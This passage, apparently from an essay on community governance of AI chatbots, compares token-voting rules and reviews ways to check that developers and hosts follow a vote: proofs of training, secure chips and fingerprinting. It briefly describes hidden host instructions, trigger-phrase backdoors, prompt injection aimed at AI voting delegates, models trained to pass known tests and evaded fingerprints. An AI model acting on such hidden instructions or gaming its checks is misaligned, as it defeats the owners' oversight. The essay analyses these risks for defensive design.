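They recommend a cap at the 88th percentile, so that wallets above that level would count as if they held only that much. In the typical subnet, the share of wallets needed for a majority would rise from 1–2% to about 20%. The result was similar with daily, weekly or monthly data. The cap scored 22% on their measure of the penalty to large holders, which they consider acceptable. The powers and the logarithm penalised large holders much less, but made a majority only two to three times harder to assemble.

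These figures are valid only if holders don't respond to the cap. Lui and Sun count wallets, and a holder with ten times the capped amount could recover full influence by splitting it across ten wallets. Splitting would take some effort on Bittensor because each subnet has a limited number of places, but the added influence could easily justify it.

Members can also sabotage a percentile-based cap by adding nearly empty wallets. If someone adds 100 of these to a community of 100 wallets, the 88th percentile of all 200 is the 76th percentile of the original 100, so the cap falls. A member whose stake was already below the new cap could do this to reduce the influence of members above it.

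### Conviction

Conviction rules give more weight to tokens that members commit for longer. Bittensor has used one since 2026 to decide who owns a subnet. The owner writes the scoring rules, so ownership affects which AI work gets paid, but nobody votes on a model's values.

According to Learn Bittensor's *Conviction*, the change responded to owners who could stop managing a subnet and still collect their share of its new tokens. There was also a dispute over three subnets that a team called Covenant controlled. TAO Daily's *Bittensor Community Presses Const on the Conviction Upgrade* reports a plan to activate the rule on those subnets first so that the community could take them back. Const, a co-founder of Bittensor, summed up the rule as "Stake times time is your conviction."

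Bittensor's *Conviction locks* gives the formula. Someone who locks m of a subnet's tokens indefinitely, starting with conviction c₀, has after time t

c = m − (m − c₀)e^(−t/τ),

where τ is currently about 43 days. Starting from zero, conviction reaches about half of the locked amount after 30 days and 95% after 129 days. By default, locks decay instead: the tokens gradually become free, and conviction rises for a while and then falls.

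A single account can take over a subnet that is more than a year old if it has the most conviction and that conviction exceeds 18% of the eligible tokens, which exclude tokens the protocol owns or has destroyed. In Bittensor's fictional example, a subnet has 6 million eligible tokens, so a challenger needs more than 1.08 million units of conviction. By the formula, a validator who indefinitely locks 1.2 million tokens reaches that level in about 100 days, and one who locks 2.4 million reaches it in 26 days.

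The conviction rule therefore stops somebody from borrowing tokens for an afternoon and taking control, but it doesn't weaken a large holder who is willing to wait. Conviction is proportional to the amount locked, so holders gain nothing by splitting tokens between accounts, and small holders don't catch up with large ones who have waited equally long. TAO Daily's *The Joint Analysis That Could Reshape Conviction Before Its Next Layer Ships* notes that on some subnets a single outside wallet already holds more than the operator. On those subnets, conviction could transfer control to the larger holder. The article adds that a takeover might alienate the many holders who invested because of the original operator.

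Bittensor has already had to correct the rule. Under the version in its *v431 upgrade*, a subnet changed hands once total conviction exceeded 10% of its tokens, and the account with the most conviction became the owner. Owners who locked tokens to defend themselves therefore helped reach the takeover threshold. *The V446 Upgrade* then describes excluding destroyed and protocol-owned tokens from the token count, which lowered the threshold. Bittensor's *Conviction Normalization* (2026) acknowledges that this made takeovers cheaper on most subnets. The current rule, from August 2026, raised the threshold to 18% and counts only the conviction of the challenger's account and its backers.

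A conviction rule for a chatbot's owners would have much the same strengths and weaknesses as Curve's lock-up. It would also delay new members who had good reasons to object.

### One vote per verified person

Giving each person one vote removes the advantage of wealth completely. The hundred owners could check one another's identities on a video call, but that would be impractical for a chatbot with 5 million users. Proof-of-personhood methods are designed to show that an account belongs to a real person who hasn't already registered, preferably without revealing who that person is.

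To check that each account belongs to a different person, some systems use government documents, some use biometrics, and others rely on existing members to vouch for new ones. Tests of intelligence, like the one Sentient used to distribute shares in Dobby, are a poor choice now that AI models can pass most tests a person could take in a browser. Sharma and colleagues suggest biometrics or physical identity documents as a defence against bots and multiple accounts.

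World, the best-known biometric system, had enrolled more than 10 million people by 2025. It was co-founded by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. A device called an Orb photographs a person's irises and turns the pattern into a numerical code. If the code doesn't match anyone already enrolled, the person receives a credential. They can then vote without giving their name to the community running the vote. They use a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic way of proving one fact without revealing others, to show that they are enrolled and haven't already voted.

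The main privacy risk comes at enrolment. People can replace a stolen password but not their irises, and the system can detect duplicates only if somebody keeps a record to compare newcomers with. In 2024 World began splitting the iris codes into pieces held by separate organisations, so that none of them can read a code alone. In March 2024 Spain's data protection authority ordered World to stop collecting data there. In January 2025 Brazil's authority banned it from paying people for scans, because payment could undermine free consent. A few months later Kenya's High Court ordered it to delete the biometric data it had collected there.

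A scan also can't ensure that the person who enrolled is the one who votes, because people can sell or lend their credentials. Votes may be cheaper to buy, since a voter with no tokens loses nothing if the token's price falls. Proof of personhood doesn't show who belongs to the community either, so a religious group's opponents could still vote on its chatbot.

Verified identities would make the other rules workable. A community could let people keep tokens in any number of accounts, add up each person's holdings and then apply a square root or a cap to the total. But the system would have to link all of a person's accounts, which reveals more about them than a simple proof that they exist.

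### The Inclusive.AI experiments

Inclusive.AI, the OpenAI-funded project, is a rare case of researchers trying different token-voting rules on questions about AI behaviour. In each of its two experiments, participants discussed a question with an AI system, then with one another, and then voted with tokens on Snapshot.

The first experiment had 183 participants, half from the United States and half from countries such as Bangladesh, India and Pakistan. Sharma and colleagues wanted to involve people AI developers often overlook, including people with visual impairments. They showed participants a picture the image generator DALL·E had made from the prompt "A nurse is helping a CEO", and asked how such a system should handle stereotypes when a prompt leaves details open.

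Many participants didn't object to stereotypes as such. Some pointed out that most nurses are women, and many wanted several images to choose from. Participants then voted on four options: keep the current model, use additional information about the user, track and apply the user's preferences, or let users add specific tags to their requests.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups of 44 to 47 people. Two groups used quadratic voting and two used ranked voting, in which people spread their tokens over the options in order of preference. In each pair, the members of one group had equal numbers of tokens, while a fifth of the members of the other group held 80% of its tokens.

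*Aligning AI with Public Values* (Sharma, Potter and colleagues, 2025) describes the later experiment, which used the same design with 114 American adults, who received $30 each. Participants watched a six-minute clip from a 2020 presidential debate and read GPT-4's interpretation of it. They could choose to keep the current model, or to have it provide more specific facts, let users give feedback, or analyse the speakers' emotions. The researchers also interviewed ten journalists, who cared more about emotion and narrative than the public did.

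The table shows the average share of tokens that participants put on the leading option in each experiment, and the later participants' satisfaction with the process, rated on a five-point scale. The figures for the first experiment cover its first 102 participants.

| Voting rule and tokens | First: track preferences | Later: more specific facts | Later: satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic, equal | 32% | 43% | 3.89 |
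| Quadratic, unequal | 34% | 33% | 4.17 |
| Ranked, equal | 32% | 39% | 3.96 |
| Ranked, unequal | 30% | 40% | 3.93 |

Sharma and colleagues conclude that different arrangements produced different winners, but on these averages the same option led in all four groups. The same is true of the later experiment. The averages weight each participant equally, so weighting votes by tokens could still have produced a different winner.

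That is also why the first experiment could find no significant effect of unequal tokens on people's choices. It measured how people divided their tokens, and people with more tokens have little reason to divide them differently. Inequality matters when the votes are added up. If 20 people in a group of 100 hold 80% of the tokens equally, each has 16 times as many as each of the others. If votes are the square root of tokens, each has four times as many votes, and the 20 still have half of the total.

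The voting method seemed to matter in the first experiment, where people using quadratic voting allocated about 11 percentage points less to using additional information about the user. In the later experiment, the share for more specific facts ranged from 33% to 43% across groups, but each group had fewer than 31 people, so a gap of that size could easily be chance.

In the first experiment, participants rated quadratic voting as fairer than ranked voting by 0.39 points out of 5, and those with equal tokens were much less worried about unexpected results. Participants rated quadratic voting with equal tokens as the most democratic combination. But people who used quadratic voting gave the process lower marks for participation and civil liberties. The researchers asked about more than 20 aspects of the process, so some of the smaller differences are probably due to chance.

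In the later experiment, giving everyone equal tokens raised people's sense of political equality by 0.8 points. But participants were most satisfied under quadratic voting with unequal tokens, where a fifth of the group held most of the tokens. One participant liked that people with more tokens had an advantage only in proportion to the square root of the number they held.

These experiments suggest that ordinary people can understand such rules and mostly enjoy using them. They provide less evidence about which rule a community should choose, because participants had no money at risk and no reason to open extra accounts or trade votes. Each group also voted on only one question, so nobody had to give up influence on one issue to gain it on another, as they would in full quadratic voting. Some participants in both experiments doubted that developers would act on the results.

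For the future, Sharma and colleagues suggest a jury whose members are drawn by lot and replaced regularly, so that no clique can dominate. But a lottery among accounts would reward holders who split their tokens across several accounts, and a lottery among tokens would favour large holders.

### AI delegates

A community could also weaken large holders by getting everybody else to vote. The attacker who needed just over 20% of the chatbot's tokens when few people voted would need more than half if every holder voted. Most people won't study every proposal, but they might let an AI system do it for them. Members of Arbitrum, a large DAO, have proposed personalised AI voting agents.

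*DAO-AI* (Capponi, Gliozzo and colleagues, 2025) tested such an agent on 3,383 past proposals from eight DAOs. The agent used GPT-4o-mini, a small language model far weaker than current ones. For each proposal, it received the text, the mood of the forum discussion, the pattern of votes so far, the results of similar proposals and market data. It then chose an option and wrote a justification.

The agent's choice matched the winning option 92.5% of the time, compared with 76.6% for the average person who had voted at least five times. Without seeing the discussion or the votes, the agent still matched it 91.7% of the time. Capponi and colleagues take this as support for using the agent in place of an average voter.

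But most of these votes were easy to predict. In three quarters of them, the winning option had at least 98% of the voting power. The agent matched the result in 99% of the two-option votes on proposals to change a protocol, but in only 64% of the other two-option votes. When the researchers weighted agreement by tokens, the agent's lead over human voters almost disappeared (91.2% to 90.8%).

A delegate's judgment matters most in close votes. In the 156 cases where the winner had 60% of the voting power or less, the agent matched the result 54% of the time. In those votes, its choice agreed with 67% of voters on average but with only 45% of the tokens, so it was closer to the typical voter than to the large holders. If large holders chose badly, a test that rewards agreement with past winners would penalize a delegate for rightly disagreeing with them.

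The researchers also checked whether the DAO's token rose in price between three days before and three days after the vote. In three of four proposal categories, the price rose for 46 to 52% of the agent's choices, and in the fourth it rose for 32%. The corresponding range for the options that actually won was 46 to 48%. Most of these rates are close to 50%, and price changes over such a short period are weak evidence of whether a decision was wise.

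The agent's instructions were to choose whatever would "maximize the organization's long-term growth", which is different from representing a member. Such an agent might well vote for the plan to send reminders to the chatbot's users because it would bring in extra revenue, even on behalf of a member whose brother can't stop talking to the chatbot. A personal delegate would need information about its owner's values, and the owner would need a way to check how well it represented them.

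Widespread use of AI delegates could also create a new large voter. If half of the small holders used the same model, a flaw in it would affect all their votes at once, and someone writing a proposal could try to hide instructions to the model in the text. The tokens would still belong to thousands of people, but the company that supplied the model could have more influence over the result than Ana.

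## Making the model follow the vote

However a community counts its votes, somebody has to train and run the model the voters asked for. The fifth premise of the argument for stake, that the community can enforce its decision on the model, is therefore true only if the community can trust or check the people who do that work.

### From the ballot to the chatbot's answer

Suppose the owners vote for the chatbot to give both sides of the debate on assisted dying. They hire a developer to train it and a hosting company to run it. At every step except the count, they have to trust someone:

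| Step | Whom the owners must trust | How the decision could get lost |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the question | The proposal's author | The author leaves out an option |
| Counting the votes | Nobody, if hostile validators hold under a third of the stake | |
| Turning the result into sample answers | The people who write them | They give one side weaker arguments |
| Training | The developer | The developer adds other data or skips some samples |
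| Choosing a version to release | The testers | They miss bad answers to unusual questions |
| Loading the model | The host | The host runs an older or cheaper model |
| Answering users | The host | The host adds an instruction to decline the question |

The host acts last, so it can undo all the earlier steps. It could load exactly the model the owners wanted, then put a hidden sentence in front of every user's message telling the model to avoid the topic of assisted dying. Allen and colleagues note that organisations quite often claim to run one program when people suspect them of running another.

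The owners could check a decision as visible as this one by asking the chatbot about assisted dying. That would catch a lazy developer or a careless host without any cryptography. It would be much less likely to catch a chatbot that recommends one brand of sleeping pill slightly too often, or one that misbehaves only when a prompt contains a trigger phrase.

### Deposits and the price of cheating

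Under Allen and colleagues' design, the developer loses its stake unless it can prove that the training followed the vote, so the owners don't have to catch it cheating.

But slashing only sets a price on disobedience, and a developer may be willing to pay it. If cheating is worth G to the developer, and the developer expects to fail the check with probability p, a deposit of S is a deterrent only if

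p × S > G.

Suppose the company that sells sleeping pills offers the developer $10 million to favour its brand, and the developer thinks it has a one in five chance of failing the check. To deter it from accepting, the deposit would have to exceed $50 million, half the value of all the chatbot's tokens. Few developers could afford to lock up that much. A more reliable check would allow a smaller deposit, so the design depends on how well anyone can prove what happened during training.

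### Repeating the work when someone objects

One way to check a developer is to let others repeat the training and dispute the result. The smart contract can't rerun all of the training, but it can find the first point where the two sides disagree.

Each side records a commitment after every step of the computation. A commitment is a short code calculated from the computer's memory, and any change to the memory would almost certainly change the code. If the final results differ, both sides must submit their commitments from halfway through to the contract. If these match, the error is in the second half, and if they don't, it is in the first. The contract keeps halving the disputed stretch until one instruction is left, which takes about 40 rounds for a trillion steps. It then carries out that instruction itself and slashes whoever got it wrong.

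Arbitrum and Optimism, two systems that process transactions for Ethereum, already settle disputes this way. According to Allen and colleagues, the method has so far not been applicable to machine learning. One difficulty is that different chips may add numbers in a different order and round them slightly differently, so two honest developers can finish with different weights. The contract would then wrongly penalize one of them. Both sides would have to agree in advance on the exact arithmetic, the order of the examples and every random choice.

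The challenger also needs the training data and enough computing power to repeat the job. That might be affordable when the owners fine-tune a small chatbot on a few hundred sample answers, but few people could repeat months of pre-training on tens of thousands of chips.

### Proving the training without revealing it

A zero-knowledge proof would let the developer show that it had trained the model correctly without publishing the weights or the data. Checking the proof usually takes far less computation than repeating the training, but producing it takes far more.

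*VeriLoRA* (2025) presents a way to prove every step of fine-tuning, from the model's predictions to the calculation of its errors and each change to its weights. It works for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computation by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small addition to them. For example, a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 weights contains nearly 17 million numbers. LoRA can represent a change to the whole grid as the product of two narrow grids, 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096, which contain about 65,000 numbers in total, so the developer has far fewer changes to prove. The researchers tested the system on "billion-parameter models", meaning models with billions of weights at most, and still want to reduce the time and hardware it needs.

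This comes closest to what Allen and colleagues' design requires. If the owners started from an open model and fixed the sample answers in advance, such a proof could show that the developer had trained on those answers and no others, though it couldn't show that the answers were fair to both sides.

In a later paper, *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) consider proving the full training of a large language model too computationally demanding, so they prove something about the finished model instead. The developer first commits to the weights, so it can't swap them later, and then proves how well that model scores on particular texts. The computation needed for the proof doesn't depend on how long the training took.

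Producing the proof took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking it took less than half a second. These timings cover only some of the model's operations, on texts of 512 tokens (pieces of words), so a complete proof would take longer. Proving just these operations separately for each of 500 sample answers would take about 18 hours for the 13-billion-weight model.

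A test of the finished model may be more useful to the owners than a record of its training, since they care about what the chatbot tells people. They should keep the test answers secret until the developer has committed to the weights, or the developer could train the model to pass. Even then, a good score on 500 answers doesn't rule out bad behaviour on other questions.

Neither method has been shown to work on models close in size to the largest ones. Even the bigger version of Dobby, Sentient's pro-crypto chatbot, has more than five times as many weights as the largest model Liang and colleagues timed.

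### Trusting a chip

Secure hardware is much faster. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a chip that runs a program in isolation and signs the result. The developer could record commitments to the training program and the sample answers on the blockchain, run the training inside the protected area and publish the signature. Anyone could check that the signed result came from that program and that data. A host could use the same kind of chip to show which model was answering users and whether the host had added a hidden instruction.

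Allen and colleagues report that trusted computing already helps to build nearly half of Ethereum's new blocks. But the owners would have to trust the chip's manufacturer and, to some extent, the company operating the chip, because someone with physical access may be able to defeat its protections.

| Method | What people had shown by 2026 | Main weakness for the owners |
|---|---|---|
| Disputed recomputation | Works for ordinary blockchain transactions | Not yet applicable to machine learning |
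| Proof of fine-tuning | *VeriLoRA*, on models with billions of weights at most | Slow, and can't judge the sample answers |
| Proof of a finished model's score | Some operations, at up to 13 billion weights | Covers only the texts in the test |
| Secure hardware | In wide use for building Ethereum's blocks | Requires trust in the chip's maker and operator |

A community with a small model could probably combine these methods to check much of the path from sample answers to deployed chatbot.

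### Sentient's fingerprints

Sentient's scheme deals mainly with the host. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that attempts to make a model's values survive hostile fine-tuning have had little success, so they rely on the fear of losing money. Their protocol, OML 1.0, works as follows:

1. The host signs an agreement, locks up a deposit and receives a copy of the model with its own secret fingerprints, each an unusual response to a particular prompt.
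2. Whenever a user asks a question, the host sends it to Sentient's platform, which records the use and returns a signed permission. The host then runs the model.
3. Checkers, whom Oh and colleagues call provers, pose as ordinary users and ask a fingerprint question. They send the chatbot's response to the platform.
4. The platform looks for a permission for that question. If there is none, and the response matches the fingerprint, the host has used the model without permission and loses money from its deposit.

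Suppose a host skips getting permission for a tenth of its queries to avoid paying for them. A single check has a 10% chance of catching the host, but 20 checks have an 88% chance, provided the fingerprints still work.

Each fingerprint works only once, because the platform reveals it to the host when using it as evidence. A copy with 100 fingerprints and a one-year licence allows about two checks a week, whereas 10,000 would allow 27 a day. Adding that many is difficult because learning thousands of responses that are too strange damages the model's other abilities, while another model might give a response that is too ordinary by chance. Oh and colleagues choose responses just outside the model's most likely ones. They report that about 4,000 of these fingerprints survived further fine-tuning, compared with fewer than 100 when they paired phrases at random.

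That was their own test, and hosts have a strong incentive to remove or evade the fingerprints. Sentient later found that a skilled attacker could evade most fingerprinting methods, so the deposit deters hosts less than the paper suggests.

A fingerprint also shows only which model is answering. To punish a host for changing the model's values, the checkers must first establish that the chatbot runs on the community's model, and then that its values have changed. Oh and colleagues' example of a chatbot that refuses all political questions is easy to judge. But if the owners' chatbot gave four arguments against assisted dying and three in favour, reasonable checkers could disagree about whether the host had interfered.

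The scheme relies heavily on Sentient's platform, which receives every question, issues every permission and judges every alleged violation. If the platform went offline, honest hosts would have to stop answering. Sentient could also refuse permission for questions it disliked, although Oh and colleagues want a process without censorship. People who ask a chatbot about assisted dying might not want a second company to see their question.

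Oh and colleagues call the arrangement "semi-open" because only hosts who have signed the agreement have a deposit to lose. A person who obtained a copy some other way could ignore the platform, and the community would have to find them and go to court. A planned successor, OML 2.0, would make the model run only with a cryptographic signature that the community controls.

Even a perfect version of OML 1.0 wouldn't make Sentient train the model its community voted for, because it would only bind the host to the model that Sentient released.

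### Who can change Bittensor's rules

These protections are only as reliable as the rules behind them, so it matters who can change those rules. If three people can rewrite the contract that holds the developer's deposit, the owners have to trust those three people.

Bittensor shows that participants can hold stake in a network without controlling it. Its own documentation from mid-2026 states that "There is no on-chain voting today," although Allen and colleagues list it among the projects that use token-weighted voting. The network used to have a Senate, made up of the participants with the most stake in its central "root" network, but developers have since removed the Senate's code. That leaves the Opentensor Foundation's three keyholders, known as the Triumvirate, in control of upgrades and other privileged changes, which stakers can't vote down.

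Bittensor's *Governance Plan* (2026) describes a two-stage replacement. Only members of an appointed group of up to 20 proposers could submit a change. The three keyholders would have seven days to consider it, and it would go ahead if two approved.

Up to 32 reviewers could then vote on the change. Sixteen seats would go to the accounts with the most stake, averaged over time, and sixteen to the owners of the subnets with the highest token prices, excluding subnets less than 180 days old. The seats would change hands every 60 days. If at least 51% of the reviewers voted against the change, they would cancel it. If at least 75% voted in favour, it would take effect at once. Otherwise it would take effect automatically after one to two days, depending on how many reviewers objected.

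Silence therefore counts as consent, unlike in an ordinary vote. If the thresholds apply to all 32 reviewers, 17 have to object within two days to cancel a change. If 16 object and the other 16 don't respond, the change passes. This arrangement would suit urgent repairs, but two days is little time for reviewers to read a complicated upgrade.

Reviewers with seats would have equal votes, however large their stakes. But the plan assigns seats to accounts, not people, so someone with several times the stake needed for a seat could try to fill several seats by splitting that stake across accounts. The same method defeats caps on voting power and square-root weighting.

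Stakers wouldn't choose the keyholders or the proposers. Replacing a keyholder or proposer would be a privileged change, so two of the three existing keyholders would have to approve it. The reviewers could block a bad appointment, but they couldn't remove a keyholder whom the other keyholders wanted to keep.

The two-stage system had not launched when Bittensor updated the plan on 3 August 2026, and it doesn't seem to have launched since. Bittensor's *Releases* lists upgrades from August, September and October and several upcoming ones, but none of them introduces the system. They cover matters such as subnet ownership, trading and how subnets divide their rewards.

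### Covenant AI's exit

Control of Bittensor became a public dispute on 9 April 2026, when Covenant AI announced that it was leaving. The company ran three subnets and had trained Covenant-72B in what The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) describes as the largest decentralised pre-training run of a language model. Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, wrote that Bittensor had attracted people by promising that nobody controlled it, and called that promise "a lie".

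Dare mainly accused Jacob Steeves, Bittensor's co-founder, of effectively controlling the Triumvirate and making changes whenever he liked. Dare called the structure "decentralization theatre". He also accused Steeves of punishing Covenant by suspending the new tokens its subnets received, taking away its power to moderate its own channels, deprecating its infrastructure and selling its tokens at damaging moments. The price of TAO fell 15% within two hours.

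Steeves replied the next day that he couldn't suspend a subnet's new tokens and had no more privileges than an ordinary TAO holder (The Block, *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit*, 2026). He had sold some of his tokens in Covenant's subnets because, he said, the subnets weren't running. The sales came to less than 1% of what he had invested in Dare's teams. He admitted temporarily stopping Dare from deleting posts that he described as honest criticism, and said he didn't know what the complaint about infrastructure meant.

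Both men could be partly right. In April 2026, a subnet's share of new tokens depended on how much TAO flowed into it, so any large holder could reduce it by selling. Steeves could have hurt Covenant this way without special powers, though sales as small as he describes may have had little effect.

The Block reports that Steeves didn't answer the accusation that he controlled the keyholders. A blockchain can show that two keys approved an upgrade, but not who persuaded the people holding them. On the evening of Covenant's exit, Steeves wrote that Bittensor "will invent lock-based subnet ownership", and the conviction rule went live in July without a vote by stakers. This suggests he had considerable influence over the network's rules, whether or not he could have imposed the change alone.

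When Covenant lost confidence in those rules, it could leave and continue its work elsewhere, but investors who held its subnets' tokens could only sell them or hope somebody else would take over the subnets.

### Who is legally responsible

If a chatbot gives somebody dangerous medical advice, that person may sue its owners. Allen and colleagues expect uncertainty about liability to discourage people from governing AI collectively. A company's shareholders can normally lose only what they paid for their shares. Members of a DAO that hasn't taken a recognised legal form may not have this protection, because American courts can treat people who run a business together for profit as a general partnership, in which each partner is personally liable for the debts.

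Federal courts in California have allowed two such claims against DAOs to proceed. In *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO* (2023), the court let users who had lost money in a hack sue holders of the project's governance token as partners. In *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2024), the court let a claim continue against three investment firms that had allegedly taken part in governance, but dismissed a fourth because the plaintiff had alleged too little about its role. Both were early rulings, and neither found anyone liable.

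If taking part in governance increases a member's risk, a cautious member has a good reason not to vote. Ana might even be safer selling her tokens than using them to make the chatbot more careful.

A DAO can reduce the risk by adopting a legal form. Since 2024, Wyoming has recognised a type of nonprofit association for DAOs with at least 100 members, so the hundred owners would just qualify. Members aren't liable for the association's debts merely because they belong to it. But the association can't pay out its profits as dividends, and Oh and colleagues want a community's members to share what their model earns.

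Control also matters under US securities law. A token is less likely to count as a security if the network behind it has no "central party", meaning a person or group with operational, economic or voting control. If voting token holders automatically formed such a group, almost any DAO would have a central party. In *Regressive Decentralization?*, the commentator jemhs argued that most working governance systems failed the standard that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) set out in a March 2026 interpretation.

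The SEC's staff took a softer view in updated answers, listed under 2 November 2026 in *Crypto@SEC*, the agency's running list of crypto statements. EconoTimes' *SEC Staff Says Broad Token Governance Alone Does Not Establish Central Control* (2026) reports that the staff generally don't treat unaffiliated holders as a group just because they vote. The holders would also need a separate agreement or understanding to act together, and actual control of the network as a group. To count as broad-based, governance must be transparent, follow set rules and involve many kinds of stakeholder. No single stakeholder or coordinated group can hold most of the authority, even indirectly.

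The staff also list powers that suggest a central party, such as being able to change the code, alter the voting procedure, reverse transactions or shut people out without anyone else's consent. A foundation that hosts the voting can be a central party if it has control, as Bureaucracy Times' *The SEC’s New Crypto Test* (2026) points out.

By these standards, Bittensor's three foundation keys look like a warning sign, though the staff's answers don't decide the status of any particular token. The hundred owners might have a problem too, because Ana and Ben together have enough votes to win under token weighting, and a private agreement to vote the same way could make them a central party. In *SEC Staff Says Token Holders Who Vote Don't Automatically Control a Network*, Daodu (2026) raises a similar doubt about Uniswap and Aave, a lending service, because a private company may have disproportionate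 influence over each.

The day after the update, the staff accepted that a network called Canton had no central party, but they relied on what its representatives told them. The staff's general answers have no legal force, and the Commission has neither approved nor rejected them. The answers also cover only how to classify a token, so they wouldn't protect the owners from a user who sued over the chatbot's advice.
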